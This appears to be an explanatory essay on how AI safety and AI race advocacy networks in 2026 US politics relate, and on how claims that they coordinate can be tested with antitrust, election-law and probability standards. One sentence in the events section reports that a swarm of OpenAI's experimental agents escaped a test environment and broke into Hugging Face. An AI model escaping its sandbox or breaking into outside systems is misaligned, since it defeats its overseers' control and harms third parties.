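# AI safety advocates and AI race advocates: how they relate, and how to test for coordination

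## The two camps and the claims of coordination

Two kinds of advocates argue over how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence. Safety advocates do public or policy work to slow, pause or regulate advanced AI because of its risks, which they say range from cyberattacks to human extinction. Race advocates want faster development and lighter rules to beat a rival, usually China. By the congressional elections of November 2026, both had become serious political forces in the United States, each with its own network of election-spending committees. Each accuses the other of being a front for moneyed interests, and a few critics think the two work together. These are largely accusations of coordination, meaning conduct that two parties have agreed on or that one of them directs.

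### Who wants AI slowed

The most demanding safety advocates want work on the most capable models to stop. The Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's nonprofit, called for a pause in 2023. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, an article hostile to the whole movement, reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes an international agreement to gather AI chips into declared facilities and monitor their use. ControlAI, a campaign group in London, wrote a British bill to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and consulted on an American one that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced, according to *TIME*, as quoted in Sayer Ji's *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026). Ji has since corrected the title's claim that the American bill was drafted in London.

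Other safety advocates ask for rules but would let development continue. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*). Scott Wiener did similar work in the California senate. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to back candidates who share this view (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

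Some of the people giving the warnings also build the technology. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 as a more safety-focused laboratory, and the two companies now compete for customers, staff and investors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, shared standards among companies, and international cooperation in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". The pause campaigners do not treat him as an ally. Around the time of Anthropic's stock-market debut in November, Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Nate Soares of MIRI and ControlAI's leaders signed a "MisAnthropic Statement" accusing the company of exploiting its safety reputation for commercial and political ends.

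Many safety advocates come from effective altruism or move in its circles. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* describes it as a loose philanthropic movement whose members try to use data and argument to work out where their money and time will help most. Global catastrophic risk, including risk from AI, is one of its three main causes. Amodei says he is not part of the movement, though many people in his family and professional circle are.

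Many people who worry about AI belong to none of these groups. When the 2023 pause letter appeared, researchers who study present harms such as discrimination criticized it for focusing on speculative ones. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that this division also describes people's views poorly, because the two groups support many of the same policies and people split along other lines on questions such as open-source models and the power of AI companies.

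### Who wants to race

The best-known race advocates are investors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are the main funders of Leading the Future, a political network that says it opposes policies that stifle innovation or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta runs its own political committees, partly to fight state AI rules. A separate nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, supports the Trump administration's approach.

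National-security hawks reach the same conclusion for different reasons. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* reports that Vice President JD Vance told reporters in September 2026 that China was engaged in a long-term AI race and that the United States had to "stay ahead of the curve". Chip sellers, above all Nvidia, gain from fast development wherever it happens, so their interest in exports conflicts with the aims of hawks who want to keep China behind. On this one question, Amodei, a safety-minded executive, takes the hawkish position. Pigman (2026), in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, reports that he has met Senator Elizabeth Warren to back a ban on sending Nvidia's powerful chips to China, while the Trump administration supports the sales.

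Companies are not single actors either. Brockman dropped a planned second donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Carson had sought donors at OpenAI as well as Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's 2025 article *There’s an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C*. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 texts by leading AI executives from 2017 to 2025 for how far each trusts technology to solve social problems, and found a broad spread of positions that grew more polarised after the launch of ChatGPT. The sample is small, but the spread is evidence against treating "Silicon Valley" as having a single view.

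Some people belong to both camps. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. But TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that month that Anthropic and OpenAI had both just released new frontier models, and that nobody had named a model that the call would delay. Elon Musk is even harder to classify. He warned about AI for years, helped create OpenAI in 2015 as a safeguard, amplified an exposé of a safety group in April 2026, and endorsed pacing in September.

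### From the pause letter to the midterms

The public argument took its current form in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

By 2025, public discourse had shifted from safety and ethics towards rapid action, according to Pérez-Urbina. In American politics, advocates of speed increasingly based their case on competition with China. The Trump administration promoted light regulation. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a plan to spend more than $100 million on the 2026 elections. One of its first advertisements, for a Texas congressional candidate, was about American technology investment and the race to beat China, and did not mention AI directly.

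The specific legal dispute was over preemption, a federal law that would override state laws on AI. Congress had passed no general AI statute, and dozens of states had introduced hundreds of proposals. Leading the Future wants a single national framework, and an early advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Public First's side objects to freezing state laws before adequate federal safeguards exist. The two sides therefore disagree about which government should write the rules as well as how strict they should be, and a politician can favour federal regulation and still side with the race advocates.

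Both networks use the same two legal forms. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on things like advertising. It must report its donors, and it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby and do some election work without publicly naming its donors. If a 501(c)(4) passes money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the source, and the public may never learn who paid. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action worked this way and was then the only AI-related 501(c)(4) doing so. News reports often confuse the two forms. Pigman, for example, calls Public First Action a super PAC.

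| | Public First network (safety) | Leading the Future network (race) |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Public First Action | Build American AI |
| Main super PAC | Public First | Leading the Future |
| Democratic arm | Jobs and Democracy | Think Big |
| Republican arm | Defending Our Values | American Mission |

Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026. In a Democratic primary in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent heavily against Bores, and Public First spent heavily for him. He lost in June. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the industry, told Michigan Public that the antagonism between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

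Events outside the campaign then began to shape the debate. In July a swarm of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month more than 1,000 AI lab employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI that reached an enormous audience. Within days Amodei published his essay and a loud campaign against safety advocates began. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

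In November, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won, as did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, though many of those 41 held safe seats. Both networks had concentrated on the primaries and largely withdrew from direct support in general-election races, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Much of the electorate had priorities outside both networks' agendas. For example, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

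### Four claims about who is behind whom

Claim (a) is that safety warnings are industry marketing or a bid for favourable regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the firms they govern. Vance said that AI companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", but he didn't name a company or explain what it would gain. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that heavy rules cost large firms little and small ones a great deal, so an agreed slowdown would protect whoever is already ahead. Sacks and Vance both speak for an administration that has tried to stop states from regulating AI.

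Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes several versions of the claim and rejects them all. In one, companies talk about danger to sell their products, since software powerful enough to end the world should also be able to do office work. In another, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular, he says, is regulatory capture. Alexander is a blogger who has long sympathized with effective altruism, so he is not a neutral source. His distinctions are still useful because evidence for one version may not support the others. For example, a company can profit from sounding dangerous and still be hurt by the rules it asks for.

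Claim (b) is that safety groups are a concealed network run by a few billionaire donors. Sacks has also made this charge, calling organisations with ties to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). In a post quoted by Quartz, Leading the Future called its opponents "Sam Bankman-Fried 2.0", after the cryptocurrency founder and effective altruist who went to prison for fraud, and alleged that they had "the same people" and "the same funding".

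A much longer version is The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The article uses past jobs, political donations and grants to link the organisers of the July open letter to two funders: Dustin Moskovitz, whose philanthropic organisation is Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The investor Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper as a student. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, makes a narrower allegation of astroturfing (paid or directed advocacy presented as spontaneous). It says that staff of the Center for AI Safety built Humans First, a supposedly grassroots group, to promote safety policy to conservatives. After Sacks and Musk spread the story, the newsletter cited it in asking readers for paid subscriptions. AFP notes that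 effective altruism has no leader, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. The Centre's head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes".

Claim (c) is the reverse claim, that companies manufacture race advocacy through fronts. Its main proponent is Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 posts from the weeks around Coxon's resignation, sorted them into nine lines of attack and looked at who was posting. He found an overlapping web of accounts with ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz and the industry's political groups. Johnston concedes that safety groups are well funded too, and that some of the loudest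 critics have no known industry ties. He concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". Lorenz and Johnston make a more specific allegation in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*. They link several meme accounts that mocked safety advocates to Leading the Future, partly because one of the accounts appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers.

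Claim (d), that the two camps secretly work together, has fewer and vaguer proponents. Stewartson (2026) comes closest to stating it plainly, in *The Puppy Gets It, Or Humanity Dies*, a post on his subscription newsletter. He writes that the industry has polarised the country around "two seemingly opposite views", that AI will kill everyone or that nobody may regulate it, and so pushed his own view, that AI is a dangerous financial bubble, out of the debate. He does not describe an agreement between the two sides. Johnston's study of the backlash lists Stewartson among the people posting heavily against safety advocates, as one of a few on the left who dismiss their fears as hype.

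Other writers make weaker or partial versions of the claim. Salon (2024) held the loudest "doomers" disproportionately responsible for "launching and sustaining" the race they warn about, because they popularised the idea of human-level AI and many then went to work for the companies building it. This claim is about the effects of their actions and doesn't require secret coordination. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* alleges that Amodei and Altman want a "duopoly", though groups linked to their companies had fought each other in the Manhattan primary. Ji stresses that ControlAI's only publicly named funder also led an early investment round in Anthropic, which would put one man's money behind both a ban on superintelligence and a frontier AI company. Prospect interprets the overlap differently, suggesting that both camps grew out of shared ideas about humanity's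 far future and sincerely believe what they preach.

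## Defining coordination so that it can be tested

Someone who says that safety advocates and race advocates "are coordinated" may mean that one donor pays both, that their leaders have made a deal, or only that both profit from public fear of AI. Different evidence would refute each claim. A testable claim has to name the parties, what they agreed to do, roughly when, and how they communicated. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court objected that a complaint alleging a seven-year conspiracy among telephone companies named no specific time, place or person, which would have left the companies with little idea where to begin in answering it.

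Accusations about AI also vary in how easily they can be tested. Lorenz and Johnston name several meme accounts and the political network that they believe is behind them, so records of who paid for the accounts could prove them right or wrong. Stewartson's charge that the industry has polarised the country is much vaguer, and it is hard to think of a record that would refute it.

### Six relations between two advocates

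On a given issue, two advocates can be related in six ways:

- Independent disagreement: they want different things, and each settled on its position alone.
- Independent agreement: they want the same thing, and each got there by its own reasoning or from the same public evidence.
- Mutual benefit without contact: they back the same rule for different reasons, and at least one of them profits from the other's campaign without having arranged it.
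- Common sponsorship: the same source pays both, whether or not it tells either of them what to do.
- Explicit agreement: they have communicated, and each has committed to do something, such as dropping a demand or staging a quarrel.
- Impersonation or direction: one of them secretly speaks as the other, or gives orders to a group that appears independent.

Only explicit agreement and direction count as coordination. A donor who funds two groups has the chance to coordinate them, but the shared funding doesn't show that the donor did so. Impersonation is closer to fraud than to cooperation, because if a race group ran a fake safety account to make its opponents look ridiculous, the safety groups would be the victims.

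These relations hold between particular pairs of people or groups on particular issues. Amodei and the China hawks agree about chip exports, while the network that Anthropic funds fights Leading the Future over preemption. A finding about one pair is therefore weak evidence about "the two camps". The relations can also overlap, since a donor who funds two groups may also give orders to one of them.

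### Bootleggers and Baptists

The idea of mutual benefit without contact comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) by Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In 1976 he had joined a government council to review proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some feared he would succeed in getting rid of them.

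He argued that firms want protection from competition, technological change and losses, and that a rule with a respectable public purpose can provide it. His example is laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

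Yandle describes no meeting or payment between the preachers and the bootleggers. So if an AI company and worried citizens both support a rule that would profit the company, his theory explains their alliance without assuming they coordinated.

The theory applies to both camps. On the safety side, the Baptist could be a researcher who fears extinction, and the bootlegger an established laboratory that can easily afford to comply with new rules. On the race side, the Baptist could be a hawk who fears Chinese dominance, and the bootlegger an investor who wants to keep state regulators away from his companies. Yandle wrote about imposing rules, but the same logic applies to removing them. One person can also be both, such as an executive who sincerely fears AI and expects to profit from its regulation.

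The theory has limits. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, an article from 1999, himself called it "perhaps novel but crude". It has become a standard idea in regulatory economics without much systematic testing. The label is also ambiguous, because Yandle and the economist Adam Smith (a living one) later widened it to cover four patterns. The John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the Growth of Social Regulation* (2015) summarises them:

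- covert, in which bootleggers adopt the Baptists' rhetoric
- noncooperative, in which the two pursue the same goal separately
- cooperative, in which bootleggers support Baptist groups
- coordinated, in which government leads a coalition of both

The noncooperative pattern is the only one in which both sides benefit without contact. A critic who calls an alliance "bootleggers and Baptists" is therefore not necessarily claiming that the two sides communicated. On a hostile reading, Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action fits the cooperative pattern, and Leading the Future's advertisement about beating China fits the covert one. Both readings assume a profit motive, which needs separate evidence.

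### Within a camp and across camps

Much of the documented coordination in this dispute is between allies. Tegmark, Hendrycks, Soares and ControlAI's leaders agreed on a text when they signed the statement against Anthropic. Leading the Future and Public First each have a Democratic arm and a Republican arm. Such coordination is normal in politics and usually lawful.

The leading American case on joint lobbying, the Supreme Court's *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), also involved two rival camps that accused each other of using fronts. A group of truckers sued 24 railroads and their public relations firm, which had prepared publicity against heavy trucks and made it look like the spontaneous opinion of independent citizens and civic groups. The railroads counterclaimed that the truckers were running the same kind of campaign against them. The trial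 court found that the truckers had used the same "third-party technique" but condemned only the railroads.

The Supreme Court reversed that judgment. It held that the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, does not stop people from joining together to seek a law, even one that would create a monopoly. Hiding the sponsor did not change this. The ruling concerned only antitrust law, so it does not protect against other rules, such as those on reporting donors. The justices also contrasted joint lobbying with agreements to fix prices or divide markets. By that distinction, AI companies may jointly ask Congress to slow the whole field, but a private deal to delay their own models could raise an antitrust question.

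The truckers and railroads used the same deceptive method while trying to damage each other, so proof of a front group on one side, or on both, is no evidence that the two sides are working together. The Stanford Review linked safety organisers to safety donors, and Johnston linked critics of safety to the industry's political groups. Even if both accounts are right, they describe coordination only within each camp.

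An investigator also has to decide who belongs to which camp before looking for links, because a critic who chooses the classification after finding a link can make almost any connection look sinister. Anthropic is difficult to classify. Sayer Ji emphasises that ControlAI's only publicly named funder led an early investment in Anthropic. If Anthropic counts as a race organisation because it builds frontier models, the funder has funded both camps. If organisations are classified by their policy work, Anthropic belongs with the safety advocates on state AI laws, and the funder has funded two members of the same camp who now quarrel in public.

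### What antitrust courts require beyond similar conduct

Competition law has dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Rival firms often raise their prices at about the same time. Their executives may go to prison if the firms agreed to do it, but a firm that only watched the others and followed has usually broken no law.

*Twombly* shows how judges distinguish an agreement from parallel conduct. In 1996 Congress ordered the regional telephone monopolies to share their networks with new competitors. Customers later sued, alleging that the monopolies had all obstructed the newcomers and had also agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that the case should be dismissed because the alleged facts were consistent with an agreement but did not suggest one. Each company had a strong reason of its own to resist newcomers, whatever the others did. And companies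 that had always been monopolies might well stay in their own territories and expect their neighbours to do the same.

The justices found two other pieces of evidence insufficient. The companies belonged to the same trade associations, which the justices treated as normal for firms in one industry. A chief executive had said that competing in a neighbour's territory "might be a good way to turn a quick dollar", but wouldn't be right. The justices pointed out that this was only part of what an article had reported him saying, and that a judge could consider the whole article.

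Both AI networks largely withdrew from the 2026 election after the primaries. A suspicious observer could call this a truce, but each network had a plausible reason of its own to withdraw, because many of the seats were safe and the primary effectively decided them.

Courts call the additional evidence "plus factors". Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues (2011), in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law*, define these as actions and outcomes that are largely inconsistent with firms acting alone but largely consistent with explicit coordination. (William Kovacic was a federal trade commissioner when they wrote the article.) They list the main ones:

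- The firms acted against their own interests, unless they were following a collective plan.
- Only concerted action can rationally explain what happened.
- The firms created opportunities to communicate regularly.
- The industry's results, such as extraordinary profits, suggest successful coordination.
- The firms had no plausible legitimate reason for suspicious conduct, or gave a contrived one.

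These vary in strength. Opportunities to talk are weak evidence in AI policy, where some of the leading figures on opposite sides once worked together at OpenAI. Kovacic and colleagues cite a much stronger example from a federal appeals court case. Suppliers to Alabama towns had raised their prices while keeping the same distribution of municipal contracts year after year. The judges thought the odds of that were minuscule unless the suppliers had been communicating.

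In advocacy, the nearest equivalent would be two groups publishing the same unusual clause or factual mistake, with no public source that both could have copied. Another would be a group dropping a demand its members care about just as an opponent cancels an advertising campaign against it.

Kovacic and colleagues complain that courts rarely rank plus factors, and they propose using probability theory to rank them. Leslie (2021), in *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation*, criticises federal judges for increasingly taking each piece of evidence separately, finding that it could not prove a conspiracy alone, and then giving it no weight. Someone judging whether advocates are coordinating could make the same error by dismissing a shared donor, then a shared consultant, then a shared draft, without asking how likely all three would be together.

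The antitrust approach works well against accusations that rest on similarity, because it requires the accuser to rule out the ordinary explanation. It works less well on sincere believers. It is odd for a firm to knowingly give up profit, but an activist may give up a salary out of conviction, so sacrifice is much weaker evidence of a pact in politics than in business. The approach can also miss front groups, because it was designed to find agreements between rivals, and a front has no interests of its own to act against. Finally, journalists and voters usually cannot demand the other side's internal documents, as plaintiffs can once their complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

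The legal threshold is also high because judges worry that a mistaken finding of conspiracy could cost an innocent firm triple damages and discourage normal competition. That reason may not apply elsewhere. Kovacic and colleagues suggest requiring less evidence where the consequences are milder. Similarly, a reporter needs less evidence to ask further questions than to publish an accusation.

### What election law requires

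Election law has a test for contact between outside spenders and campaigns. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *What is a “coordinated communication”?*, an advertisement or other message is coordinated with a candidate or party if it meets three conditions:

- Payment: someone other than that candidate or party pays for at least part of it.
- Content: the message is electoral in one of several listed ways. For example, it may urge a vote for or against a named candidate, republish campaign material, or mention a House or Senate candidate to local voters in the 90 days before the election.
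- Conduct: the payer and the campaign interacted in one of several listed ways. The candidate may have requested the message, had a material part in decisions about its content or timing, or discussed campaign plans with the payer.

A shared contractor or former employee who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days can also satisfy the conduct condition by using or passing on information that mattered to the message. When a message meets all three conditions, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) treats the spending as an in-kind contribution, which a super PAC is not allowed to make.

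Unlike antitrust law, this rule does not require an agreement. If a candidate suggests an advertisement and a super PAC produces it, they have coordinated even if neither promised anything. The rule makes exceptions for innocent similarity. Under most of the conduct standards, using information from a public source does not count as coordination. A contractor or committee can also protect itself with a written firewall policy that separates the staff who serve the campaign from the staff who serve the outside group, unless specific evidence shows that information passed between them.

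The rule's wording dates from 2010 and was still in force in August 2026, but a Supreme Court decision that summer changed the law around it. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) reports that on 30 June the Court struck down limits on parties' spending in coordination with their own candidates. JD Vance, then a Senate candidate, was one of the plaintiffs who brought the case in 2022. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the limits on individuals' gifts to candidates and parties remain. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* adds that other restrictions on coordinated spending remain too. The super PACs on both sides of the AI dispute therefore still may not coordinate with candidates,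 but a party may now spend without limit on advertising it plans with its own candidate.

For judging advocates, the biggest gap is that the rule covers only contact with candidates and parties. It would not cover a secret agreement between Leading the Future and Public First to leave each other's candidates alone, if no candidate or party was involved. Nor would it cover an advertisement about preemption that named no candidate or party, or most research reports and lobbying. A group can therefore comply fully with the rule and still coordinate with another group. A proven violation would connect a group to a campaign, not to the opposing camp.

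Under the rule, sharing a contractor is not enough to show coordination. The contractor must also have used or passed on private information that affected the message. An investigator can usefully apply the same test to a consultant who has worked for two AI groups by asking what the consultant knew, who received that information, and what the recipient did differently as a result.

### What each relation predicts

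The table sets out what to expect under each relation. Its last column rates how well each kind of evidence separates them.

| Evidence | Independent disagreement | Independent agreement | Mutual benefit without contact | Common sponsorship | Explicit agreement | Impersonation or direction | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Opposed | Same | Same on the rule that helps both | Same or opposed | Same, or opposed for show | Front follows its director; impersonator may caricature the other side | Poorly |
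| Money | Separate donors | Separate donors | Separate donors; one side profits from the rule | One source pays both | Payments possible, not necessary | Director pays the front, often through intermediaries | Well for sponsorship, partly for direction |
| Staff | Normal overlap for a small field | Normal overlap | Normal overlap | Perhaps more overlap, through the sponsor's contacts | Go-betweens who carry private information | Director's staff or contractors do the work | Only if the shared person's role is known |
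| Wording | Shared jargon | Shared jargon and public sources | Shared public arguments | Perhaps phrases from the sponsor | Unpublished phrases or plans in common | Director's drafts under another name | Well, if no public source exists |
| Timing | Both react to news | Both react to news | Both active when the rule is at stake | Activity may follow grants | Matching moves without a public trigger | Front acts on instruction and may stop when payment stops | Well, if no public trigger exists |
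| Costs borne | Each pays to defeat the other | Each pays for its own campaign | Profit-seeker leaves when the rule stops paying | Group may lose its grant if it changes position | Each makes concessions that depend on the other's | Director covers the front's costs | Partly |
| Internal documents | Plans to defeat the other | Own reasons, no deal | Estimates of profit, no deal | Grant terms, perhaps no instructions | Promises and checks on compliance | Orders, scripts and approvals | Best of all, but rarely public |

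Some observations fit all six relations. People in both camps know one another, use the same technical vocabulary and post more when AI is in the news. The burst of argument after Coxon resigned in September would have happened under any of the six. Overlap is informative only when it exceeds the prediction of a null model, which estimates how much overlap to expect in a field this small if nobody coordinated.

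Opposite public positions are weak evidence against coordination, because two groups secretly staging a quarrel would take them too. The groups' losses in the quarrel are better evidence, because partners in a staged fight should avoid doing each other serious damage, while real opponents will accept losses in order to win.

Shared unpublished wording is strong evidence of private contact between two groups, but it does not show whether they agreed to work together or one directed the other. Two equal partners might share a draft, and so might a company and its front group. To tell the difference, an investigator needs to know whether each side made promises or one side gave orders, which usually requires documents or a witness.

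### When both quarrels and agreement count as proof

Anyone who believes the two camps secretly work together can easily explain away evidence against it. A believer can call it a cartel when Amodei and Altman agree in public, and theatre when groups linked to their companies attack each other. Using both replies breaks a basic rule of probability: if agreement is evidence for the claim, a lack of agreement must be evidence against it.

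Suppose a critic thinks there is a 10 percent chance that two groups are colluding. She expects that next month they will either quarrel or agree in public, and thinks the two equally likely. If a quarrel would raise her estimate to 15 percent, then public agreement has to lower it to 5 percent. With $C$ for collusion, $Q$ for a quarrel and $A$ for public agreement:

$$P(C) = P(C \mid Q)\,P(Q) + P(C \mid A)\,P(A)$$

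$$0.10 = 0.15 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5$$

Her estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold next month, weighted by how likely each outcome is, so it cannot go up in both cases. If she would become more suspicious whatever happened, either her estimate today is too low or the events aren't really evidence for her.

Stewartson comes close to treating public conflict as evidence of coordination when he calls the two camps' views "seemingly opposite". The American Conservative interprets an agreed slowdown as a cartel. A reader who accepted both arguments would count both conflict and agreement as evidence of coordination, so neither the fight over Bores in Manhattan nor Altman's endorsement of Amodei's essay could weaken the theory.

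Other claims about AI advocates can also be framed so that any evidence seems to support them. A company can be accused of trying to capture the regulator if it asks for regulation, and of greed if it resists. Someone who finds no donor behind a safety group can conclude that the donor is well hidden, or that a critic of safety groups with no industry ties is being paid secretly. Johnston avoids this last mistake by accepting that some critics have no such ties.

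Believers in coordination can always say that the proof may be in documents nobody has seen. American courts once had a rule that, read literally, let a lawsuit continue on roughly that basis, as long as the plaintiffs might eventually find supporting facts. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Twombly*, objecting that a literal reading would let plaintiffs proceed on optimism alone.

A claim of coordination can be tested only if its proponents state beforehand what would count against it. One testable version is that between late 2025 and November 2026, officers of Leading the Future and Public First agreed to limit their spending against each other's candidates. If that is true, the officers must have communicated privately, and each network should have spent less than it had reason to wherever their candidates competed. Their heavy spending on opposite sides of the Manhattan primary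 counts against the claim. A defender could answer that the deal excluded Manhattan, but that is a new, narrower claim that needs its own evidence.

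## Comparing what the two sides ask for

Public positions are the easiest evidence to collect about AI advocates, but they are among the weakest evidence of coordination. They still come first because anyone who claims that two groups share an agenda should be able to show what each has asked for, though many accusers compare slogans instead.

### Coding proposals instead of slogans

How often a company writes about safety is a poor guide to the policies it supports. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found that forms of "safe" rose from 64 uses in 2022 to 687 in 2024. These are raw counts, so some of the rise may only mean that the company published more. Classifying companies by how often they wrote "safety" would have counted OpenAI as a safety advocate in 2024, but in August of that year it opposed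 SB 1047, a prominent California safety bill that the governor then vetoed.

Executives' warnings are weak evidence of what they want from governments, because an executive can describe a danger at length without asking any government to do anything about it. In his sample of executives' texts, Pérez-Urbina found that a common tactic was to acknowledge a risk and then offer more technology as the answer.

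A better unit is a specific proposal that an organisation can accept or refuse, as shown by a bill, testimony or an official statement. Some rules help:

- State the proposal exactly. "Federal regulation" is useless, because Leading the Future and Anthropic both say they want it. They differ over whether Congress should cancel state laws before it has passed strong rules of its own.
- Date every position, since several groups have changed theirs.
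- Don't credit an organisation with whatever its staff sign. Meta's chief scientist signed a letter on slowing AI in July 2026, which doesn't make the letter Meta's policy.
- Leave silence blank. A group that has never mentioned chip exports isn't neutral about them.

### What the proposals would do

Preemption can mean cancelling state AI laws without replacing them, or replacing them with federal ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium of the first kind from a budget bill. In *Failing the Future*, an essay urging race advocates to moderate, Leicht describes how they moved early in 2026 from asking for a moratorium to asking for a "national framework". He suspects that much of the talk about a framework is cover for blocking regulation altogether. Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, campaigns for uniform federal rules, according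 to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law applies to developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. The law does not require outside audits.

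The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed was tougher than the final law and would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, though companies in New York have only 72 hours to report an incident.

The main bill on chips is Representative Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, which would treat exports of advanced AI chips rather like arms sales. Officials would have to notify Congress before licensing a sale to China or another adversary, and Congress would have 30 days to block it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026 by a large bipartisan majority, despite a burst of hostile posts from conservative influencers.

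The Future of Life Institute's call to ban superintelligence would prohibit its development only until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* gives the text, which had over 50,000 signatures at the time. Someone who expects neither condition to be met soon would see little difference from a permanent ban.

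### Two calls to pace the frontier

Proposals for a negotiated slowdown range from preparing for one to starting one now. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), published by employees of AI companies, asks only for preparation. It calls on the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. It argues that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that slowing down alone would put any company or country at too great a disadvantage.

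In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi strongly supports the letter and explains that its cautious wording attracted so many people because they could sign without agreeing that the time to slow down had come, or that AI might kill everyone. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he thinks AI companies must coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Dean Ball signed although he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. thezvi also reproduces a rough count from the first evening, when the signers included about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's.

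OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, though it was a petition about restraining companies like them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft and complained that "emerging risks" could suggest hacking incidents to the public but something close to extinction to the signatories.

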